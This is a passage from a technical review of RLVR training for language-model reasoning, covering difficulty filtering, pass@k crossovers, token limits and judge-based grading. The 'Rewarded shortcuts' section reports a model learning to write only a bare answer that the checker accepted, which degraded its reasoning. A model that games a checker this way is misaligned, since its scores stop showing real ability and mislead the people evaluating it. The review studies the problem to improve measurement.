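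All five two-sided filters beat unfiltered training, and all six one-sided filters did worse. A 7B model scored 41.8 when trained on the 0.3–0.7 band and 39.6 when trained without a filter.

The individual scores are noisy. AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, has 30 problems, so each additional problem the 3B model solves raises its AIME score by 3.3 points and its five-benchmark average by 0.67. The standard error of the difference between two averages is roughly 2 points, estimated from the benchmark sizes and without counting variation between training runs. The 0.3–0.7 band's lead of 3.8 points over unfiltered training is a little under two standard errors. The differences among the three narrowest bands are far too small to rank them. On the 7B model, about two-fifths of the 0.3–0.7 band's lead comes from solving four more of the 83 competition problems in the AMC benchmark.

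Noise may also explain the odd result at the top of the table, where dropping only all-wrong groups lowered the average from 26.3 to 24.9 and dropping only all-correct groups lowered it to 24.2, but dropping both raised it to 27.3. (The five scores listed for that last filter average 28.1.) The result is odd because neither kind of group supplies a gradient from the correctness reward, so replacing either with new problems should put more useful groups into each batch and, if anything, help. Bae and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting and use of the right language, so an all-wrong group could still carry some signal, though one that has little to do with mathematics.

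Pooling the runs gives stronger evidence. The six one-sided filters average 24.9 and the five two-sided filters average 29.1, a gap that is hard to attribute to luck on a few benchmark problems. The variance argument explains why the two-sided filters did well, but not why the one-sided filters did worse than no filter.

When trained only on problems in the narrowest band, with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6, the model overtook unfiltered GRPO's best validation score in less than half the updates. But the filter rejected so many problems that filling a batch took many more rollouts, which could make the whole run take longer.

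Filtering once before training worked less well than filtering online. With a 0.2–0.8 band, selecting problems by the starting model's pass rates gave an average score of 26.3, the same as no filter. Using a stronger model to judge difficulty gave 28.4, and the online filter gave 29.8. Bae and colleagues also had the starting model and the trained model attempt the same batches from the online filter. Later batches were harder for both models, so the filter had produced a curriculum of increasingly hard problems even though the band's limits were fixed.

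### Two opposite results on hard problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a dataset to train on when the budget covers only a tenth. They ranked the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by how often the starting model solved them in five attempts. In separate runs, they then trained on the easiest tenth, the tenth nearest the median, the hardest tenth and a random tenth, with eight rollouts per problem and the same number of updates in each run.

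The hardest tenth won on all three models. The figures are gains in percentage points on GSM8K test problems.

| Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth also worked best on a task that involves tracking objects through a series of swaps, although the pool there had only 125 problems, so the model trained on just 12, seeing each about 80 times. With Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker on GSM8K, the choice of problems hardly mattered, with a gain of 40.3 points from the hardest tenth and 39.4 from a random tenth. Gains this large on grade-school arithmetic may partly come from learning to finish answers and format them as expected, which the experiment does not separate from better reasoning.

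*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the reverse. The researchers sampled eight attempts at each training problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and trained separate models on different groups of problems. Models trained on the problems with no successful attempts averaged lower across five benchmarks than models trained on the full set, by 5.75 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 11.24 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.07 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct.

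| Training problems | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Full set | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| All eight attempts correct | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| At least one correct, not all | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| None correct | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

These losses are relative to training on the full set. Compared with the starting model, training on the unsolved problems changed the average by +0.97, −0.68 and −1.56 points, so it had little benefit but did not clearly harm the models. The DeepSeek result is weak evidence either way, because even training on the full set did not improve that model.

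The middle group's small lead over the full set is also weak evidence. For the 1.5B model, the lead is 0.45 points, which is less than the 0.67 points that solving one more AIME problem adds to the middle group's average. Another table in the same paper gives the full-data 1.5B model an average of 36.67 instead of 37.63, which suggests that differences of less than a point mean little.

### Rewarded shortcuts

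The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in separate GRPO runs, each on a single problem. They used ten easy problems (all eight attempts correct), ten medium ones (some correct) and ten hard ones (none correct). Averaging their five benchmark scores gives 31.1 for the starting model, 35.1 after training on an easy problem, 35.5 after a medium one and 32.6 after a hard one.

Results for the hard problems varied widely around their average. Three of the ten problems never produced a reward, and the models trained on them changed little. On the other seven, the model learned to give the correct answer almost every time. Four of these seven runs raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, from 64% to between 66% and 71%. The other three lowered it, in one case to 48%. The best and worst of all thirty runs both used hard problems, averaging 39.8 and 26.0 across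 five benchmarks.

In the harmful runs, the checker had often rewarded a bad solution. For example, one geometry problem requires the model to combine two parallel lines, a 130° angle and a right angle. The model wrote only "40" in an answer box, and the checker accepted it because 40 is correct. Training on this problem taught the model to skip the reasoning on other problems too. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, mostly within the first 20 of 58 updates, and its accuracy on MATH-500 then fell from 65% to 48%. A sudden drop in response length could therefore be an early warning.

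Lucky answers make up a larger share of successes on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by a guess or a faulty shortcut in 1% of its attempts, whatever the problem. If it also solves a problem properly in half of its attempts, lucky answers account for about 2% of the rewarded rollouts. If it solves the problem properly in only 0.5% of attempts, they account for two-thirds. GRPO makes this worse because it reinforces rare successes most strongly.

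Some problems are hard only because the answer key is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a man takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the question asks for the total cost. The model correctly answered $574, but the key gives $41, the cost for one day. A filter that keeps the problems a model always fails will also keep errors like this, and a rollout can earn a reward on them only by matching the incorrect key.

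### What "hard" measures in the two studies

The two studies define hard problems differently. Pikus and colleagues use the lowest-ranked tenth of a dataset, while the MATH study uses problems that the model failed in all eight attempts. A problem's rank depends on the rest of the dataset, so the hardest tenth of an easy dataset might contain problems that the model solves a third of the time.

Pikus and colleagues also recorded how often a group was mixed, meaning that it contained both correct and wrong rollouts. On GSM8K this happened in 30% to 40% of updates with the hardest tenth of problems, 19% to 25% with the medium tenth and 4% to 8% with the easiest. If the pass rate on the "medium" problems had been near 0.5, nearly every group would have been mixed. The model must therefore have solved them nearly always or nearly never for most of the run, and the large gains suggest it was nearly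 always. Difficulty bands are supposed to select problems that produce mixed groups, and the hardest tenth produced the most. Across models and subsets, the share of mixed groups explained about two-thirds of the variation in improvement.

In the one-problem runs on MATH, by contrast, nine of the ten hard problems began with an average reward of 0.02 or less. At a pass rate of 0.02, only 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. The tenth problem began at 0.43, although the model had failed it in all eight screening attempts, and training on it produced the best result of the thirty runs.

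The MATH study also tests the definition within a single setup, using sets of problems that the model had failed once, twice, four times or eight times in a row. As the definition became stricter, the 7B model's average after training fell from 42.0 to 39.2, 37.7 and 35.5. The 1.5B model's fell from 34.0 to 33.3, 32.6 and 31.9. These declines would be expected if models benefit from training on problems they can sometimes solve, since the looser sets contain more of them. The DeepSeek model showed no trend.

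However, the pass rates behind the definitions explain more than their wording does. In a second experiment, Pikus and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 25% of the time on 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems, which with five attempts means at most once. The model therefore probably failed all five attempts on most of the hardest tenth, which makes these problems much like the unsolved ones in MATH. At 95% confidence, a problem with no successes in five attempts could still have a pass rate as high as 45%, and one with none in eight could have a pass rate as high as 31%. The same label can therefore cover both problems the model can nearly solve and problems far beyond it.

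Other differences between the studies could also contribute. Pikus and colleagues penalized drift from the starting model a hundred times as strongly (0.1 against 0.001), which may have limited the damage from rewarded shortcuts. They also compared the hardest tenth of problems with other tenths, whereas the MATH study compared unsolved problems with the full set. Neither group tested the other's definition of hard problems on its own model and data, so the pass-rate explanation is the most likely but remains unproven.

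### Moving the band during training

If the best difficulty changes as a model improves, a difficulty band with fixed limits may be too easy late in training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, using three random seeds. The staged curriculum moved through five overlapping bands, from pass rates of 62.5–87.5% down to 12.5–37.5%. Training advanced to the next band when accuracy on a separate set of 128 problems stopped improving, and resumed from the best checkpoint so far.

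| Training rule | Mean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.4 |
| No filter | 64.4 |
| Fixed band, 37.5–62.5% | 64.5 |
| Full set, easiest first by initial pass rate | 65.2 |
| Staged, best checkpoint in the 25–50% band | 65.9 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the 12.5–37.5% band | 64.1 |

The staged curriculum beat the fixed band with every seed, by 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 points. If anything, the comparison favored the other rules, because Li and colleagues reported the highest test score those rules reached at any point in the run but chose the staged checkpoint without looking at the test set. Still, the average gain of 1.4 points is about 19 of the 1,319 test problems, and simply ordering problems from easy to hard produced half of that gain.

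Unlike in Bae and colleagues' experiment, the fixed band gave almost the same accuracy as no filter, with far fewer updates. Its best scores came after 450 to 700 updates, while the unfiltered runs continued for 7,473. The reduction in rollouts was much smaller. Only 11% to 18% of the problems Li and colleagues tracked lay in this band at the start and end of an unfiltered run, so most of the problems the model attempted would have led to no update.

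Li and colleagues conclude from the last row that the hardest band is too difficult, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of that band from the effect of further training. Before advancing, they always trained for another 100 updates in the current band to confirm that progress had stopped. During those extra updates in the 25–50% band, before any harder problems were introduced, accuracy on the separate problems fell from 64% to 55% with one seed and from 68% to 56% with another, and barely changed with the third.

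They also measured how quickly a filter based on initial pass rates goes out of date. Of 270 problems that started in the 37.5–62.5% band, only 56 were still there at the end of an unfiltered run. Part of this turnover is measurement noise, since 41% had already left after 100 updates, when the model had changed little. The ranking of problems by difficulty remained fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. That may be why the fixed ordering worked well even though its pass rates were out of date.

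Yu and colleagues reweighted problems instead of removing any. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with eight rollouts per problem, dividing the advantages by √p̂ to favour hard problems or by √(1 − p̂) to favour easy ones. The easy weighting made faster progress early in training, but the hard weighting did better later. After training, the hard weighting was best on AIME 2025, while the easy weighting was slightly ahead in single attempts on two easier benchmarks.

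A method called A-GRAE shifts weight from easy to hard problems as the average reward rises. It also reduces the advantages of correct rollouts while the average reward is low, to keep the model's answers varied. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised pass@1 from 76.5% to 78.3% on MATH and from 10.3% to 11.3% on AIME 2025. These gains come from both changes together, so the difficulty schedule achieves less by itself.

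*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) divides the problems into categories and learns which to draw from, instead of using a pass-rate band. It favours the categories with the greatest expected learning gain, which it estimates from the advantages that the training algorithm has already computed. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the estimate has to use their absolute size, which gives the method a soft preference for medium difficulty. Its developers also tried a reversed curriculum, which severely limited the model's performance. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised pass@1 by about one point over GRPO on both MATH and AIME 2025.

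### Which results bear on new abilities

Most of these experiments measured only single-attempt accuracy, which cannot distinguish sharpening from expansion. Bae and colleagues, Li and colleagues and the MATH study therefore provide evidence about efficiency but do not show whether the trained models have new abilities.

Pikus and colleagues measured up to pass@8 on the 15 questions of one AIME 2025 exam. Within eight attempts, the starting Qwen3-4B solved five questions, the version trained on the hardest tenth of problems solved six, and the version trained on medium-difficulty problems solved four. They describe the improvement from five to six as better generalisation to harder problems, but it is a difference of only one question.

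The MATH study's researchers took the thirty models, each trained on a single problem, and tested them on the MATH-500 problems that the base model had failed eight times. All thirty scored zero. This result gives no sign that training expanded the models' reasoning abilities, but the test was weak because each model had only one training problem and one attempt per test problem.

The same researchers also cite the model's internal activity as evidence of new abilities. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. During training on the full set, 13 features developed a measurable link to reasoning that they did not have at first. The researchers conclude that RLVR creates reasoning behaviours that the base model lacks. But they fitted the autoencoder to the fully trained model, so it was likely to pick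 out that model's habits, and a model can use a habit more often without becoming able to solve any new problems. One of the four features they describe in detail responds to the phrase "The final answer is", which concerns the format of an answer.

Only Yu and colleagues tested difficulty-based methods at large k. They tested A-GRAE, Self-Evolving Curriculum, and GRPO-LEAD, which gives hard problems more weight. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The figures are percentages, and AMC23 is a set of 40 competition problems.

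| Model | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | 96.3 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 95.0 | 10.3 | 46.7 | 92.5 |
| Self-Evolving Curriculum | 77.6 | 94.7 | 11.3 | 49.0 | 92.1 |
| GRPO-LEAD | 77.8 | 95.0 | 11.0 | 47.3 | 92.3 |
| GRPO with A-GRAE | 78.3 | 96.5 | 11.3 | 56.7 | 97.5 |

Self-Evolving Curriculum and GRPO-LEAD improved accuracy on single attempts, but the base model solved more problems on MATH and AMC23 within 256 attempts. On AIME 2025, they led the base model by less than one problem. In these runs, choosing or weighting problems by difficulty made the model more reliable but did not clearly increase the number of problems it could solve.

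A-GRAE is the exception on AIME 2025, where it leads by 10 points at 256 attempts, or three of the 30 problems. When Yu and colleagues tested its two parts separately, the shift from easy to hard problems mainly raised pass@1. The gains at large k came mostly from the other part, which reduces the reward for correct answers early in training and is unrelated to the choice of problems.

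## Repeated-sampling comparisons of models before and after training

Comparing a model's pass@k before and after training can show whether, within a stated number of samples, training only made existing solutions more reliable (sharpening) or also made new problems solvable (expansion). If training only sharpens, the trained model should score higher at k = 1 and the base model should catch up as k grows. If it also expands what the model can solve, the trained model should keep part of its lead.

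Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on many models. They found that the trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. Researchers call this reversal a crossover, and it is the main evidence for the ceiling claim.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The comparison covered three kinds of task.

| Task | Starting models | RLVR training | Benchmarks |
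|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero, DAPO | AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench; also HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for Code-R1 |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

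Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per attempt (about twice that for DeepCoder). They set the temperature to 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. They ran 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

The base models overtook their trained versions on every mathematics benchmark as the number of samples per problem (k) grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but lost that lead at large k. The curves for programming and image problems were similar.

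Training makes a model's answers less varied, which could explain why the trained model does worse than the base model at large k. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of the trained 7B model until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety is at most part of the explanation.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

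For the ceiling claim to hold, the base model must also be able to solve every problem the trained model solves. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In programming, the base model solved nearly all the problems the trained model did.

Yue and colleagues then tested how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's reasoning. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's most typical responses. They conclude that the base model was already likely to produce such reasoning.

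Perplexity is a weak test of whether the base model could produce a solution itself, because it averages over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution would have a perplexity of 1.10 without one crucial token, which the base model chooses only once in 10,000 times. That token raises the perplexity only to about 1.11, even though the base model would almost never complete the step that depends on it. The result therefore shows that the base model can predict the trained model's style of writing, but not that it would take every necessary step. The result also covers only two problems, which are too few to generalise from.

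### Six algorithms and a longer run

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms to check whether the crossover was specific to one. They trained on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, sampled eight rollouts per problem, and did not penalize drift from the base model. The table gives percentages on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The GRPO row comes from step 150 of a run that continued to step 450.

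| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
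| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These results are less one-sided than the pass@k curves. All six algorithms beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ were also slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. The leads are at most six problems, so they are not good evidence that RLVR expands what a model can solve, but they show that it does not always reduce the number of problems solvable within 256 samples.

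The trained model's loss at large k grew with further training. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3 points while its pass@256 fell by more than 4. By step 450 the run had gone through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, so the decline may partly reflect repetition. With 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8, the trained model did somewhat better at large k, though the base model still overtook it. A weak penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which would be surprising if drift causes the loss.

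### The contrast with distillation

Distillation trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it, one trained with RLVR (Oat-Zero) and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at all values of k. They conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that a model lacks, while current RLVR cannot.

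The distillation result shows that pass@k can detect an expansion of reasoning ability on these benchmarks, which makes the lack of expansion after RLVR more informative. But the comparison is uneven because the distilled model learned from a far larger teacher. DeepSeek had also trained that teacher with RLVR, so the comparison doesn't show where the teacher's own abilities came from.

Yang made a more controlled comparison, starting every run from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the same pool of 8,000 problems. Four runs used GRPO for 100 updates, and a fifth used supervised training on worked solutions to 1,405 of the problems. Yang tested the models on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest 700. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), a GRPO model scored 23 points above the base model and the supervised model scored 12 points above it. All four GRPO models fell behind the base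 model near k = 200 and ended 10 to 17 problems behind it, while the supervised model ended 24 problems ahead.

At 4,096 attempts, only the supervised model differed from the base model by more than chance would explain. The comparison supports Yue and colleagues' contrast for short runs, but 100 updates may be too few to show what longer RLVR can do.

### Lucky answers

Because the checker tests only final answers, some successes at large k may be luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. If a base model's wrong reasoning leads to more varied answers than the trained model's, luck could raise the base model's pass@k more.

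Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. They took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read every solution that reached the correct answer. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The crossover also appears in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

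Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, using a stricter measure called CoT-pass@k. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the written chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

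One of their examples involves a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model's solution treated the rhombus as a square, put the intersection of its diagonals in the wrong place, and still reached the correct answer of 480. Ordinary pass@k counts the problem as solved.

The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers, since DAPO's training problems were all math problems with whole-number answers.

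### How the reasoning was graded

There were too many solutions for people to grade, so Wen and colleagues graded them with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the model each problem and solution and asked it to identify any omissions or errors in calculation, logic or concepts, then give a yes-or-no verdict on the reasoning. The model graded each solution three times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if it passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times.

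Repeated grading reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If the judge misinterprets a problem or is biased against terse solutions, it may make the same mistake all three times. This bias is a particular concern because missing steps count as errors under the prompt.

Wrongly rejecting solutions also lowers the base model's score more than the trained model's. Suppose the judge rejects 20% of sound solutions at random. If the base model has only one sound solution to a problem among its 1,024 attempts, it loses credit for that problem 20% of the time. A trained model with ten sound solutions would lose credit about once in ten million times. Wrongly accepting solutions favors the base model if it produces more flawed solutions with correct answers than the trained model does, because it then has more chances to receive undeserved credit.

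Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, and the cases they published are flawed solutions by the base model that the judge rejected. These cases confirm that lucky answers occur, but do not show how often the judge rejects sound solutions or accepts flawed ones from the trained model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes to a judge's setup, such as where the instructions appear, can shift scores by as much as the reported gains. CoT-pass@k results are therefore a good reason to distrust ordinary pass@k on AIME at very large k, but they give a poor estimate of how much of the base model's score is luck.

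Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. This is compatible with the ceiling claim, since the model must already produce some sound reasoning for GRPO to reinforce it. On hard problems, most rewards can still go to answers that are correct by luck, as in the earlier example.

Their own training run bears more directly on expansion. They repeated DAPO's training and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. The average pass rate on these problems rose during training, so the model learned to answer some of them. But the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose more slowly, and the model saw all of these problems repeatedly during training.

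### Longer training on more varied tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, that RLVR might need more time to find new solutions than most of these runs allowed. Wen and colleagues summarise the paper as suggesting that earlier experiments kept to one domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before real exploration could begin.

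The ProRL team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting from a reference model, which the team periodically replaced with a recent version of the model in training. The penalty therefore limited drift between replacements but did not tie the model to the original base model for the whole run.

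The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had done worst. On some tasks, the team reported, the base model never found a correct answer in any of its samples, while the trained model always succeeded. At the sampling budget they used, this is a very large expansion. The base model's true pass rate may not have been zero, but even a rise from 1% to 100% would be striking. However, a pass rate alone does not show whether a model fails a puzzle every time because it lacks the reasoning or because it never writes the answer in the required form.

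Longer training did not prevent a crossover in mathematics. Yang gave the released ProRL model and its base model 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems. The ProRL model led by 11.4 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.1 points at k = 128. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team also acknowledged some pass@k losses. Yang did not test logic puzzles, so both results can be right. The same training may have enabled the model to solve some new puzzles while making it unable to solve some competition problems.

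Extra steps also eventually stop helping. *BroRL* (2025) reports that a later version of the ProRL model plateaued after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. Another 535 steps with the same settings left its mathematics score at about 62.0, and its score on reasoning puzzles fell from 62.1 to 61.5 over the last 310 of those steps. A separate run from the same plateau used a similar total number of rollouts, but with 512 per problem for 107 steps, and reached 62.6 in mathematics and 62.7 on the puzzles.

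This fits the earlier calculation that larger groups mainly help with hard problems. But the differences are only about a point, and average scores do not show whether any problems became solvable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science and mathematics model whose developers used both ideas, with a long training stage followed by one with larger groups.

### Whether the crossovers are larger than chance

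Pass@k curves are smooth, which can make a crossing between two models' curves look more certain than it is. The estimates at k = 100 and k = 101 use the same rollouts, so a lucky batch moves both by almost the same amount. Separate error bars at each k do not show whether the difference between the curves changes sign.

Yang therefore tests the whole curve at once. For each problem and each k, the method subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's, then averages over all problems to give one difference curve. To estimate how much this curve could vary by chance, Yang multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number and repeats this 4,000 times. In each repetition, a problem's random number is the same at every k, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring points. The simulated curves determine how wide a band must be to contain the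 true curve at every k with 95% confidence. The data support a crossover only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

Yang first tested nine public RLVR models with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, on 500 problems from MATH-500 and 500 from another training collection. Four were SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four visibly fell behind their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the 7B Qwen model met the standard for a supported crossover. Its band fell below zero only from k = 114 onward, and by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the nine results remained significant after Yang corrected for the higher chance of a false positive when testing many models.

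The test found no significant crossovers, but it may have missed real ones. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, it had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one Yang estimated for ProRL in this setting. Yang calculates that an 80% chance would require 8,000 problems. Adding attempts per problem helps much less than adding problems, because the result depends on a small share of problems and only a larger set contains more of them. At a strict significance threshold, about a million rollouts give an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss if they cover 4,000 problems, but only 49% if they cover 1,000.

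Yang then tested four models on the 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that also appeared in DeepScaleR's training data. Each model had 128 attempts per problem, and the limit was 32,768 tokens. Leads are in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, starting between k = 11 and 61 |
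| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, starting between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Both 1.5B results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Crossovers therefore do occur in some models, but RLVR does not always produce them. The 7B models differ from the smaller ones in training as well as size, so the comparison cannot show that size explains the different results. It also does not show that the two 7B models gained new abilities, since neither had a clear lead at k = 128.

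### How token limits distort the curves

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. Base models often write longer responses than their RLVR versions, so a low limit lowers their scores more. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at largest k tested | Crossover |
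|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Supported |

More than half of the trained model's apparent lead at k = 1 disappeared when the length limit was high enough for both models to finish their responses. Cut-off responses can also distort results at large k. If a base model can solve a problem in 5% of attempts but the limit cuts off four-fifths of those solutions, its measured pass rate is 1%, and its pass@64 falls from 96% to 47%. If the limit cuts off every correct solution, extra attempts do not help.

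The distortion can also favour the base model. In programming tests with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 50% of the base model's responses and 61% to 82% of those from the two trained models. Both trained models scored below the base model at every k up to 64. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, both trained models led at k = 1, and the results did not support the conclusion that the base model overtook either of them at larger k.

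Cut-off responses do not account for Yue and colleagues' main result. When Yang retested the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen models from SimpleRL-Zoo, even a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off fewer than 2% of the base models' responses. When the limit does cut off more of a base model's responses, as it did for DeepScaleR's, it usually hides a crossover.

### Formatting and the 29 newly solved problems

An automatic checker may also reject a correct answer because the model did not mark it as expected. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, graded responses twice to separate formatting from reasoning. Strict grading required the correct answer inside the right tags, while lenient grading required only the correct answer. A short GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of tagged answers from 9% to 53%, but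 lenient accuracy changed much less.

Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into separate features. They fitted it to the base model and all the training checkpoints together to avoid the bias of fitting it only to the final model. The features that grew stronger during training mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. When they artificially strengthened these features in the base model, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, about the same as after GRPO, while its lenient accuracy changed only modestly.

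Formatting errors can make sharpening look more impressive than it is. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer in 30% of attempts but formats it with the required tags in only a fifth of those. Its measured pass@1 is 6%, and its pass@64 is 98%. Training that teaches only the tags would raise pass@1 to 30% and leave pass@64 almost unchanged, without improving the model's reasoning.

The model also became better at reaching correct answers, not just at formatting them. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This increase does not show whether the model could solve new problems.

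One experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after training on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. When the base model always chose its most likely next token, it failed 29 problems that the trained model solved. When sampled 64 times on each of these problems, the base model solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt and a pass@8 of 78%.

These improvements are sharpening, but the test was unlikely to find anything else. The base model could already solve the selected problems fairly often, and failing a problem once is weak evidence that a model can't solve it. Even for problems selected this way, a result of 29 out of 29 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with the base model being unable to solve about 10% of them in 64 attempts. A better test would start with hard problems that the base model still fails after many attempts, then check how many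 the trained model solves.

### What the curves count

When k equals the number of attempts at each problem, the gap between two pass@k curves is

(newly solved problems − lost problems) / all problems

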